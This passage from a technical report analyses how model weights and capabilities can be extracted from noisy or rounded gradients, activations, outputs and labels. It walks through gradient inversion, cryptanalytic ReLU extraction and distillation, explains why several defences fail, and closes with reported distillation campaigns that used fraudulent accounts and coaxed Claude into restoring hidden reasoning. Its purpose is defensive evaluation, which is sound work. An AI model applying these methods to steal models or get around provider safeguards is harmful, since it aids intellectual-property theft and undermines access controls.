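Noise can still slow the search, because one jump is a small part of the gradient. If 500 of 1,000 units are on and their scaled rows have similar lengths and unrelated directions, the whole gradient is about 22 times as long as one jump. Noise slightly stronger than the gradient would increase the number of queries the search needs from 50,000 to 5 million. But once the attacker knows where the boundaries are, they can estimate all the rows together by regression, since each noisy gradient is the sum of the scaled rows of the units that are on at that point, plus noise. About 300,000 gradients at widely spaced points would give each row to within 10%.

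Making the noise depend on the query does little to stop an attacker from averaging it out, because all the points in a cell share one gradient and the attacker can query different points instead of repeating one. An interface that lets researchers edit activations allows the small movements this requires, but ordinary text doesn't, because tokens are discrete.

The attacker may also be able to estimate slopes from the outputs instead of using the noisy gradients. If the interface returns outputs with a noise of σ, the outputs at two points a distance s apart give the slope between them with an error of σ√2/s. In the two-unit example, the slope along the line is 1 when t is above 0. With an output noise of 0.1, points 0.01 apart give an error of 14, but points 5 apart give an error of 0.03. The function is linear within a cell, so moving the points farther apart inside it doesn't make the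 estimate less accurate. A developer that adds noise to gradients therefore has to protect the outputs as well.

Experiments on noisy explanations are scarce. Milli and colleagues tried SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the input, and found that it made copying the model barely harder. But SmoothGrad adds noise to the input rather than to the gradients, and the averaging removes much of its effect. Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment in which altering the released explanations changed an attacker's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. They add that researchers often test such defences against a fixed attacker, who doesn't try to average repeated answers or otherwise reconstruct the explanations. Milli and colleagues thought it unclear whether differential privacy could prevent attackers from reconstructing a model from its explanations.

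### What a parameter gradient contains

A gradient over all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. For a linear layer y = Vx + b, let g be the backward signal, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to each coordinate of y. The gradient for the weight that connects input i to output j is gⱼxᵢ, and the gradient for the bias of output j is gⱼ.

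Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, recover a layer's input by dividing an output's weight gradients by its bias gradient. If the input is x = (2, −1) and the bias gradients are g = (0.5, 3), the weight gradients are (1, −0.5) for the first output and (6, −3) for the second. Dividing the first pair by 0.5 or the second by 3 gives (2, −1).

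Researchers who sent the text may learn nothing new from x, but g depends on the weights of every later layer. Suppose y passes through ReLU units into a second layer with matrix U and backward signal g′. For each active unit, the matching entry of g is the dot product of g′ with one column of U. Bias gradients give the attacker both g and g′. If a layer has no biases, an attacker who knows x can divide the weight gradients by x. Each query supplies an input and an output of the same linear map, so the attacker can recover U by regression. Noise on the gradients adds errors to both the inputs and outputs of the regression, which the attacker can correct in the same way as for noisy activations.

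In *Gradient Inversion Transcript*, Chen and Liu (2025) use these equations in an attack meant to recover other people's training images rather than the weights. They rearrange the equations to compute each layer's input from the gradients, and treat the unknown weights as trainable parameters. Training on inputs whose gradients they know implicitly recovers the weights. For large models this requires a lot of computation and is numerically unstable, so they replace the exact equations with small general-purpose networks. They report that the attack outperforms other attacks when the gradients are inaccurate.

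### Gradient inversion

Most research on noisy parameter gradients concerns private data. In federated learning, many clients train a shared model by sending gradients to a server instead of their data. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes the basic *gradient inversion* attack on this setup. The attacker starts with random data, computes its gradient, and adjusts the data until that gradient matches the client's. With text, the attacker adjusts vectors, then replaces each with the nearest token.

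*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) improves on an earlier attack, DAGER, which exploits the structure of the gradient. With T tokens in a batch, the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of T products of the kind above. If T is smaller than the model's width, the gradient normally reveals the subspace that contains all T inputs. DAGER tests candidate tokens and keeps those whose vectors lie in the subspace. Noise moves the correct vectors slightly outside it, so the test fails, much as the binary search does. TIGER instead adjusts the vectors gradually to bring them as close to the subspace as possible. On Gemma 3 4B, an open language model, noise reduced DAGER's success to nearly zero. With a noise standard deviation of up to 0.001, TIGER still scored above 70% on a measure of how many words it recovered.

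Mixing more examples into one gradient doesn't reliably protect them either. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) recovered meaningful text from gradients that combined as many as 128 examples.

These attacks usually assume that the attacker knows the model's weights, as every client in federated learning does. An outsider studying a closed model doesn't know the weights and usually chooses the input text. Gradient inversion therefore matters to the developer mainly when researchers ask for gradients on text they haven't seen, such as customers' conversations or the training data.

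### How much noise DP-SGD would add

DP-SGD clips each example's gradient to length C, so removing one example changes the sum of the gradients by at most C. For a single release with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, Balle and Wang's exact condition requires noise with a standard deviation of about 3.7C in every coordinate. The TIGER experiments used much less noise. If C = 1, a standard deviation of 0.001 is less than 1/3,000 of the required amount.

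The required noise doesn't depend on the number of examples, but its effect does. In a model with a billion weights, noise of 3.7C per coordinate has a total length of about 118,000C. Averaging over a batch divides it by the batch size:

| Examples in the batch | Length of the noise in the average gradient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 118,000C |
| 1,000 | 118C |
| 518,000, as in VaultGemma | 0.23C |

A single example's gradient is never longer than C, and the noise is so strong by comparison that a researcher could learn practically nothing from the noisy result. For a batch as large as VaultGemma's, the average gradient may still be useful if the examples' gradients point in similar directions. If they mostly cancel out, the noise hides the average again.

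This noise protects the individual text examples used to compute a gradient. A developer needs that protection if it lets researchers compute gradients on customers' conversations. The noise can also protect training records from additional leakage through this release, but a model trained without differential privacy may still leak them through its ordinary answers. The noise does not guarantee protection for the model's weights or for capabilities that a rival could copy.

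Differential privacy protects each example but not the batch as a whole, so a dishonest researcher who chooses the batch can fill it with 518,000 copies of one text. Every copy has the same gradient, so the average is that text's gradient, with a length of up to C, while the noise has a length of only 0.23C. Removing any one copy would hardly change the average, as differential privacy requires. But the attacker now has a fairly accurate gradient for a text they chose, and can use it to solve for the weights.

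## Rounded outputs and the extraction of ReLU networks

Repeating a query doesn't help an attacker against deterministic rounding, because every repeat gives the same answer. Rounding in steps of size s also never moves a value by more than s/2.

The researchers who copied a logistic regression model from Amazon's service in 2016 also tested rounding as a defence. Their attack on softmax models, which extend logistic regression to more than two classes, solved equations based on the class probabilities. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places made no difference. Rounding to two or three places made the copies less accurate, but still far better than copies trained on class labels alone. Rounding protected some decision trees more effectively. The attack on trees used exact confidence scores to tell leaves apart, and with three or four decimal places too many leaves had the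 same score.

Later attacks on neural networks with hidden layers depended on much smaller digits, which made rounding look more promising.

### Recovering a network from tiny differences

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, recovered networks of ReLU units from their outputs alone. Like the attack on gradients, theirs looks for points where a unit switches on or off and the slope of the output jumps. Without access to gradients, the attacker has to estimate the slopes from small differences between outputs:

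1. The attacker picks a line through the input space and compares the output at the midpoint of an interval with the average of the outputs at its two ends. If they differ, a unit switches somewhere in the interval, and the attacker narrows it down by halving.
2. At the switching point, the attacker moves the input slightly in each direction and compares the slopes on the two sides. The differences give the unit's row of weights, except for its scale and sign.
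3. The attacker works out the signs, and calculates each unit's bias from the fact that the unit's input is zero at the switching point.
4. The attacker can now compute the first layer's output for any input, and repeats the procedure on the next layer.

"Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" describes an attack that extracted a network with about 100,000 parameters, trained on handwritten digits, in under an hour with about 3 million queries. The outputs of the copy and the original never differed by more than about 0.00000003.

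The attack needs precise outputs because its first step keeps halving an interval. If the slope changes by 1 in the middle of an interval of length L, the output at the midpoint differs from the average of the outputs at the ends by L/4. Once the interval is a ten-billionth long, the attacker has to detect a difference of 0.000000000025. Carlini and colleagues therefore assumed that the target computes in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. They also assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any numbers as input.

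### Rounding to 32, 18 and 16 bits

Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested rounding against this attack in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a 2026 course project at MIT. They computed each network at full precision and rounded only the output. Keeping N bits means rounding to steps of 2^(1−N), or about 0.0000000005 for 32 bits.

Noman and colleagues first ran the original attack on three small networks, each trained with three random seeds. It succeeded in eight of nine cases at 64 bits, and in none at 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. At 32 bits, rounding changed the output by about one part in ten billion on average. That is about a million times larger than the rounding noise of 64-bit arithmetic, not below it as they state, but hardly any user would notice the change.

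They then designed an attack that spaces its queries widely, which makes slope estimates less sensitive to rounding, as well as to noise. Suppose the output has a slope of 0.5 and the developer keeps 18 bits, so outputs are rounded to steps of about 0.0000076. Two inputs 0.01 apart then have outputs about 655 steps apart. Rounding can change that difference by at most one step, so the attacker learns the slope to within 0.2%.

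The attacker widens the gap until the outputs differ by at least 64 steps, and uses the midpoint test to check that no unit has switched in between. The attacker then compares the slopes at different points, groups the jumps by direction, with one group for each unit, and fits the last layer by regression.

The table gives results for two kinds of network, with three seeds each. A 20-10-1 network has 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and one output. The output errors at 20 and 18 bits are scaled from the error measured at 16 bits.

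| Bits kept | Average output error, parts per million | Successes on 20-10-1 | Successes on 40-20-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 18 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 16 | 5 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Noman and colleagues used a generous standard, counting an attack as a success if the copy's average error was less than half the average size of the output. The best copies at 32 bits were off by about 0.01%. On a wider network, 80-40-1, the copy was off by 12% at 32 bits, 35% at 18 and 68% at 16. The attack didn't fail for lack of data, since the number of queries on that network rose from 7.7 million at 32 bits to 31.5 million at 16. They explain that coarser rounding requires queries to be spaced farther apart, and at 16 bits a unit usually switches on or off before the outputs are enough rounding steps apart.

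The paper is inconsistent about which settings are safe. The abstract gives the limit as 18 bits, where the attack mostly succeeded, while the discussion gives it as 16 and calls 8 bits safe. A preliminary test in the same paper, on a three-layer network (10-15-15-1), casts doubt on all three figures. The copy was off by 11% to 12% at 32, 16 and 8 bits, and the attack failed only at 4 bits. The test used a single seed, so it can't establish a new limit, but it is a good reason not to rely on 8 bits.

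### Would users notice the rounding?

Rounding enough to stop the attack by Noman and colleagues adds an average error of about five parts per million. They consider this a drawback, but it is negligible for most purposes. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can change a number by up to 0.4% each time the model stores one, so a few parts per million would make no difference to a researcher. Even the 0.1% error at 8 bits is smaller than the largest error from storing a number in bfloat16 once.

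Rounding is a weak defence because its success depends on the attack. Rounding to 32 bits stopped one extraction method, and rounding to 16 bits mostly stopped the newer method that followed it, on networks with at most about 3,300 parameters.

Rounding the weights instead of the outputs protects even less. Noman and colleagues found that the original attack still worked almost perfectly with 16-bit weights and broke down only at 8 bits. Rounding the output makes it change in steps, so most tiny changes to the input have no effect on it. If the developer instead rounds a weight of 0.7312 to 0.73, the output still rises smoothly, with a slightly different slope. The attacker measures that slope and gets 0.73, the weight the model actually uses. Storing Llama's weights in 4 bits also did nothing to hide its width.

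### Exact inputs can replace exact outputs

Rounding hides the exact value of the function between steps, but the position of each step is exact. Suppose a model computes 0.37x and the developer rounds the answer to one decimal place. The answer changes from 0.0 to 0.1 where the true output is 0.05. The attacker can locate this change at x = 0.1351351351 by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. Dividing 0.05 by that number gives 0.37 to about ten digits, although the developer never released more than one decimal place. If the model also adds an unknown constant, the attacker needs the positions of two steps.

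If the developer randomized the rounding, the attacker could instead estimate the true output by averaging many answers. For example, if the true output is 0.73 and the developer returns 0.7 for 70% of queries and 0.8 for the other 30%, the average approaches 0.73. Noman and colleagues also mention this weakness.

Attackers can extract networks from class labels alone, even though a label such as "dog" or "cat" is an extremely coarse output. They find points on the boundary between two labels by halving, as in the example above. The boundary is flat except where a unit switches on or off, which makes it bend. Attackers can work out the unit's weights by comparing the boundary's directions on the two sides of many such bends.

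According to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), the first of these attacks, in 2024, needed exponential time to find the signs of the weights. A 2025 attack needed only polynomial time, but its tests on trained networks used information from inside the network. Ito and colleagues recovered the signs without further queries, from the angles between boundaries that the attacker had already measured. This let them carry out the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks. Their targets had four or six hidden layers of 16 units, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

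These results suggest that the limit near 16 bits is specific to one attack, not inherent to rounding. An attacker could treat every step in a rounded output as a boundary between two labels. The method requires inputs that the attacker can adjust very finely and a model that computes precisely and gives the same answer every time. An interface for editing activations might allow such fine adjustments, depending on the precision it accepts, so a developer that relies on rounding should be careful about also offering such an interface.

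### Vector outputs and low-precision arithmetic

Most of these attacks use a single output number, but a researcher who requests the activations at layer 20 receives thousands of numbers from one query. These are the outputs of a smaller network made up of the first 20 layers. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) studies how much the extra numbers help an attacker.

If a hidden unit has input weights (3, 4) and contributes to two outputs with weights 2 and −1, switching it on changes the gradient of the first output by (6, 8) and that of the second by (−3, −4). Both changes are multiples of (3, 4), so the attacker can combine them into a better estimate of that direction. Their ratio also reveals the unit's output weights, up to a common scale.

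Abad and colleagues tested this on networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 8 or 32 units. Unlike Noman and colleagues, they ran the whole computation at reduced precision. In 64-bit arithmetic, every method they tried recovered the direction of a unit's weights almost exactly. In 32-bit arithmetic, combining the outputs reduced the directional error by a factor of 13 to 18 compared with using one output, and it required no extra queries.

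In 16-bit arithmetic, the attack mostly failed. On networks trained on handwritten digits, a typical estimate was about 50 degrees off the true direction, and only 1.1% of the attempted crossings were usable. On networks with random weights, the best method came within about 7 degrees, but it did worse than the simpler methods on trained networks. Abad and colleagues tested only this estimation step, and small errors in it would grow over the later layers of a full extraction. Developers who run their models in 16-bit formats may therefore already have some protection against such attacks, even if they don't round their outputs.

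### A defence built into training

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, tried to protect the weights by changing how the network learns them. They added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · (sum of squared differences between the weights of different units)

The penalty makes the units in a layer more alike. Kurian and Aysu reasoned that similar units would switch at nearly the same inputs, so the attacker would measure a mixture of their weights. Since the attack works through the layers in order, protecting the first layer might be enough to stop it.

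The researchers tested the method on networks whose first layers had 6,280 to 100,480 parameters. Without the penalty, extraction took between 14 minutes and 4 hours. With it, the attack hadn't succeeded after 48 hours. The penalty changed accuracy on handwritten digits by less than one percentage point. The researchers acknowledged that the defence doesn't improve theoretical security.

They also calculated a probability of attack success, which fell from 0.74 to 0.0017 for one network. But this is the chance that a random input puts the two least similar units in different states, and the attacker doesn't have to choose inputs at random.

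Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, found that the defence had worked for a different reason. In the six protected networks they examined, similar units rarely switched together when the attacker moved the input by small steps, and never did in their tests when the steps were about 0.00003 or less. The attacker could still measure each unit separately.

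The old attack failed when it sorted the measurements by unit. With 784 inputs, it matched two measurements if at least ten of their weights agreed. In a protected network with 64 units in its first layer, this rule mixed up all 64. Wu and colleagues replaced it with a rule that compares all the weights at once and also checks the biases. Recovery of the first layer rose from 0% to 100% on all six networks, with a relative error of at most 0.0000002. They didn't extract the later layers, but the defence had relied on keeping the first one secret.

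Like the first test of 32-bit rounding, Kurian and Aysu's 48-hour test was flawed because the attacker did not try to adapt to the defence.

### How large are the networks?

Keeping the architecture secret doesn't stop extraction either. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, guess a layer's width, starting from 1, and continue the attack to check each guess. In one version, if the guess is three too large, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in three zeros. The researchers recovered the correct architecture of every network they tested. The largest, 784-64-64-10, took between 44 minutes and 2.5 hours, depending on the method.

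*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) made label-only attacks faster. Its method sorted 2,000 measurements by unit in about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the 2025 method. Chen, Tang and colleagues also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a classic image classifier, from labels alone in less than 13 hours, using about 2 billion queries.

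The largest test was an attack on a network with about 935,000 parameters, but it used the network's exact gradients to find the points where the boundary bends. The attack recovered the first layer and 238 of the 256 units in the second.

| Work | What the attacker sees | Network | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Exact outputs | 784-128-1 | 100,000 | All weights |
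| Noman and colleagues | Outputs rounded to 18 bits | 80-40-1 | 3,300 | Copy with 35% error |
| Shen and colleagues | Exact outputs, but not the architecture | 784-64-64-10 | 55,000 | All weights |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels | Six hidden layers of 16 units | About 14,000 | Over 98% agreement |
| Chen and colleagues | Labels and some exact gradients | 3072-256-256-256-64-10 | 935,000 | Most of the first two layers |

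The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 is about 70,000 times as large as the largest completely extracted network in this table, and frontier models are larger still. These models also have a different structure. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that an activation function without straight pieces would prevent their attack. Chen and colleagues list later attacks on networks with other non-linear activation functions and on several kinds of convolutional network, but none on a transformer.

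The distance is reassuring for a developer that returns only final outputs. It is less reassuring for one that offers a research interface, because an attacker who can see activations throughout the model doesn't have to extract it end to end.

### Noise and depth

Abad and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Charles Fefferman which shows that, under suitable assumptions, exact knowledge of the function a network computes is enough to reconstruct its parameters. But learning theory gives some reason to think that noisy answers could protect a deep network.

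In the *statistical query* model, a learner asks for the average of some quantity over random examples, such as the output multiplied by the third input, and receives that average with a small error. It never sees individual examples. An attacker who averages many noisy answers is in a similar position. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2020 study of deep networks with random weights, which found that learnability from statistical queries falls exponentially with depth.

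Suppose the exponential decline halved the signal in the averages at each layer. After 30 layers, about a billionth would remain. If the noise on each answer were as strong as the original signal, detecting that remainder would take around 10^18 examples.

The study does not prove that noise protects a real model. Carlini and colleagues point out that it doesn't settle how hard extraction is when an attacker can choose each input and examine each answer, which the statistical-query model doesn't allow. Trained weights may also be easier to learn than random ones. Most importantly for a research interface, the difficulty comes from having to learn many layers at once. A developer that returns the activations before and after every layer splits one 30-layer problem into 30 single-layer problems.

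An attacker can recover the linear maps within a layer from very coarse outputs. In the earlier example of a row of 4,096 weights and a million input-output pairs, noise as strong as the signal left an error of 6% per weight. If the developer instead rounds each output to the nearest multiple of its typical size, most outputs become −1, 0 or 1 times that size. The rounding errors act like noise with 29% of the signal's strength, and regression recovers each weight to within about 2%.

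The developer could go further and release only the sign of each output. If the inputs are roughly normally distributed, regression on the signs still recovers the whole row of weights up to its overall scale, with an error of about 5% per weight. So one bit per output is enough to copy a linear map, but most of Noman and colleagues' attacks on small ReLU networks failed with 16 bits. In a linear map, every answer depends on the same weights in the same way, so the rounding errors average out. An attacker on a ReLU network has to work out which units are on before averaging, and any mistake in the first layer distorts the measurements of the next.

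## Copying capabilities by training on noisy or coarse outputs

Exact extraction has so far worked only on small networks, while rivals already distil large commercial models. Distillation is easier because a copy can behave like the original without matching its internals.

In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) partly reconstructed some small networks and trained the rest on class labels. In 40 runs on the two smallest, the copies agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of new inputs. Working out the units' signs without the original weights produced more sign errors, but the finished copies still agreed closely with the originals.

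### Why training averages out noise

Suppose the model's true output for some input is 2, and the developer adds either 1 or −1 to it with equal probability. Half of the student's training examples then give 3 and half give 1. If the student answers g, its average squared loss is

½(3 − g)² + ½(1 − g)² = (g − 2)² + 1

The noise adds 1 to the loss whatever the student answers, so the best answer is still 2. The same holds for any noise e that has an average of zero and a variance of σ² and doesn't depend on the input. With f for the original model and g for the student,

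E(g(x) − f(x) − e)² = E(g(x) − f(x))² + σ²

Prompt-dependent noise also gives little protection against distillation, because the errors cancel out across different inputs, as they do in regression. A deep network averages out the noise less predictably than a linear regression does, and it may memorise the noise if it trains for too long on too few examples.

A constant error still biases the student model, and correlated noise still takes more prompts to average out, as in Wang and colleagues' analysis. If every group of 100 similar prompts shares one error, 10,000 prompts contain only 100 independent errors. Averaging them leaves a tenth of the noise, compared with a hundredth if every prompt had an independent error.

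Noise added to logits biases the probabilities that the softmax computes from them, even when the noise averages zero. Suppose two tokens have logits that differ by 2, so the first has a probability of 0.88. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 to that difference lowers the average probability to about 0.78, and a student trained on the noisy probabilities will be less confident than the original model. An attacker who sees the probabilities can avoid this bias by using logarithms to recover the noisy logit differences and training on those instead. If the attacker sees only text sampled from the noisy probabilities, the bias can't be undone, but honest users also get this less predictable text.

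Sampled text is already a very noisy output. If the original model gives a token a probability of 30%, a single draw either produces that token or doesn't, so as an estimate of the probability it has a standard error of 46 percentage points. The student, the model trained to copy the original, usually learns by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each sampled token. On average, this loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the original's, so training on sampled text already averages out large errors.

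### What each kind of output is worth to a copier

Biswas and colleagues point out that a label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits of information. Similar limits for richer outputs, in a model the size of Llama 2 7B, are as follows:

| Output for one token | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|
| A sampled token, or the most likely token | 15 bits |
| All probabilities, rounded to two decimal places | Under 2,000 bits |
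| All 32,000 logits, at 16 bits each | 512,000 bits |
| Activations after each of 32 layers, at 16 bits per number | 2.1 million bits |

Repeated sampling eventually reveals how close in probability the two most likely tokens are, which can't be learned from seeing only the most likely token. A student can also learn to match hidden activations. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) describes distillation in which the student imitates the teacher at every layer. Squared loss is a natural choice for this, and with it the noise on the activations averages out as above.

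These limits are a poor guide to how useful each output is in practice. The researchers who copied models from Amazon's service in 2016 also trained copies on labels alone. Their best method chose queries close to the copy's current decision boundary. For softmax models, it took 26,000 queries on average to reach more than 99.9% agreement, about 100 times as many as solving equations with the exact probabilities. For neural networks with roughly 1,100 parameters, 108,200 label queries gave 99.2% agreement, and choosing the queries carefully hardly helped. Withholding the probabilities increased the number of queries needed but didn't prevent copying.

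Hidden activations helped attackers less than one might expect in an experiment on graph networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker 100 queries. Its method used only labels, but made more accurate copies on all five datasets than two earlier methods that also used the target's embeddings, a form of hidden activation. On the Physics dataset, its copy reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 90.6% and 89.9% for the earlier methods.

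The comparison favors labels because the new method used carefully chosen queries and the older ones used random queries. When the label-only attacker also used random queries, embeddings gave the better copy on four of the five datasets, by up to 4.6 percentage points. But on every dataset, choosing queries carefully improved the label-only copy by more than using embeddings did.

Companies often hide a language model's full reasoning and show customers only a summary. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested how much this hinders copying. They trained one 3-billion-parameter student on a larger model's full reasoning about maths problems, and another on summaries that a weak model had expanded back into something like full reasoning.

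The second student was worse immediately after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues then gave both students reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem many times and training makes the correct attempts more likely. On the two harder test sets, the students then performed essentially equally well, and both did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning but no distillation. The results were similar when the reasoning came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

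Their explanation is that distillation makes a student model more likely to find a correct solution among many attempts, and reinforcement learning then trains it to find one reliably. This second stage checks attempts against the right answer and doesn't use the teacher, so flaws in the teacher's outputs matter less. The experiments covered only maths and students of at most 3 billion parameters, so the effect could differ for a frontier model.

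### How much noise makes logits worth no more than text?

None of these experiments compares text with logits or activations for a language model, but a rough calculation shows how noise affects the difference. Take a token with probability p and suppose that the attacker knows all the other logits. In the standard statistical measure (Fisher information), one sampled token carries p(1 − p) units of information about this token's logit. One reading of the logit, with noise of standard deviation σ, carries 1/σ². A noisy reading is therefore worth about

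1/(σ² · p(1 − p))

sampled tokens.

| Probability of the token | Samples that one reading is worth at σ = 1 | σ at which it is worth one sample |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 10% | 11 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 32 |

Moderate noise removes most of the advantage of seeing logits for the likely tokens, which determine most of a model's behaviour. Removing that advantage for rare tokens would require noise so strong that the logits would also be useless for research.

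### Giving wrong answers on purpose

If a service returns only labels, the simplest way to add noise is to replace some of them with wrong ones. Podhajski and colleagues tested this by flipping 10% of the target model's labels. Copies trained with 100 queries lost 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points of accuracy.

On Physics, the copy still reached 90.0% accuracy. The target was 96.0% accurate before the defence, and flipping a tenth of its answers would lower that to about 86% for honest users, so the copy would be more accurate than the defended target.

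The flips did more damage when the attacker had only ten queries, of which one on average got a wrong answer. On Pubmed, a network of medical papers, the copy's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 57.2%, though results varied by several points between runs. Random errors are therefore more useful when queries are strictly limited, because the attacker has too few answers to average out the errors.

### Errors chosen to mislead the student

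Random errors cancel out, so some defences add errors that all push the student in a harmful direction. One of the first was prediction poisoning, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed in 2020 for image classifiers. The developer calculates how the true probabilities would change a student's weights. It then searches within a set distance of those probabilities for altered ones that would move the weights in as different a direction as possible. The distance limits how wrong the probabilities can be for honest users.

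Another approach trains the teacher to resist distillation. The training rewards it for getting the top answer right and for giving probabilities as different as possible from those of an ordinary network. Users who need only the top answer lose little accuracy, but the probabilities mislead anyone who relies on the model's confidence.

With either defence, an attacker can still discard the probabilities and train on the labels if the top answer stays correct. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on model stealing and found that altering outputs was among the most common defences. They also found that attackers can fool many defences and that others work only under specific conditions.

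A language model's text offers no such separate label, so a defence has to change the text itself. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this while the model writes:

1. The developer picks a small proxy model to stand in for the unknown student and computes the gradient of its loss on a task worth protecting, such as maths.
2. The developer makes a second copy of the proxy and moves its weights a small distance ε along that gradient, which makes it slightly worse at the task.
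3. For each possible next token, the developer subtracts the original proxy's log-probability from the worse copy's and divides by ε.
4. The developer multiplies the result by a strength λ, adds it to the teacher's own log-probability (scaled by the sampling temperature), and samples the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

The method favours tokens that the worse copy finds more likely. To see why these are harmful to learn from, let ℓ be the proxy's loss on the task and p(t) the probability it gives to token t. Training on t moves the weights along the gradient of log p(t), so the loss on the task changes in proportion to

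∇ℓ · ∇log p(t)

The same product gives the rate at which log p(t) rises when the weights move along ∇ℓ, which is the quantity measured in the third step. The developer can therefore score the whole vocabulary by running each of the two small models once, instead of training on every candidate token.

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a proxy from the Qwen family and a student from the Llama family. They aimed to make the teacher's text so harmful that training on it left the student worse than no distillation. The teacher could still solve 70% of problems while producing such text. When they instead made its word choice more random by raising the temperature, its accuracy had to fall to 20% to harm the student as much. Targeted errors thus harm the student with a much smaller loss of teacher accuracy than random ones, even when the proxy and the student come from different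 families.

But accuracy doesn't capture all of the harm to users. In one example, at a setting where the teacher got 70.8% of problems right, its answer about a painter's sales began by repeating the word "fiber" and claimed that its main role was to provide XML-RPC requests. It then solved the problem correctly. A customer would hardly accept that text, and an attacker could easily filter it out. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests of such defences should also measure whether the reasoning is fluent and usable.

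Later methods try to make the changes less obvious. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of the reasoning and accounts for whether the copier can detect the changes. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the reasoning while trying to keep all its information. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), changing 30 tokens had little effect, but more thorough rewriting reduced a student model's accuracy on a general knowledge test to about 10%, close to random guessing.

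Javaheri and colleagues tested whether antidistillation sampling does lasting harm to a student model. They trained a small student on text from a teacher at three strengths of the defence, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three made the student worse immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings did almost as well as one trained on unaltered text, and better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. The damage lasted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher had become too poor to learn from. They think even a 10% loss is probably too high for a commercial service.

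They did not test the rewriting methods or the less detectable ones, so those may work better. However, they expect any defence to fail if the resulting text still contains enough information to reconstruct the reasoning approximately, and honest users need that information too.

### Distillation campaigns since 2025

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

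By September the numbers were much larger, with Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributing more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one group of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another, so a limit on queries per account would have achieved little.

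Other developers have reported similar campaigns. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Lawfare mentions an attack that used 100,000 queries on Google's Gemini. MeriTalk reports that in a joint advisory in September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and said they had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

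Most of the detail comes from companies with a commercial interest, and outsiders can't check how those companies attributed the traffic. Javaheri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's researchers rebutted the original allegations from early 2025, before new ones appeared.

In the campaigns that Anthropic describes, the attackers used text:

- *Answers*, especially on coding, data analysis and tasks that involve using other software. Moonshot secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the replies, which gave it realistic questions as well as answers.
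- *Reasoning*. Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude restore hidden reasoning from an earlier session.
- *Grades*. DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a set of criteria, and could use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

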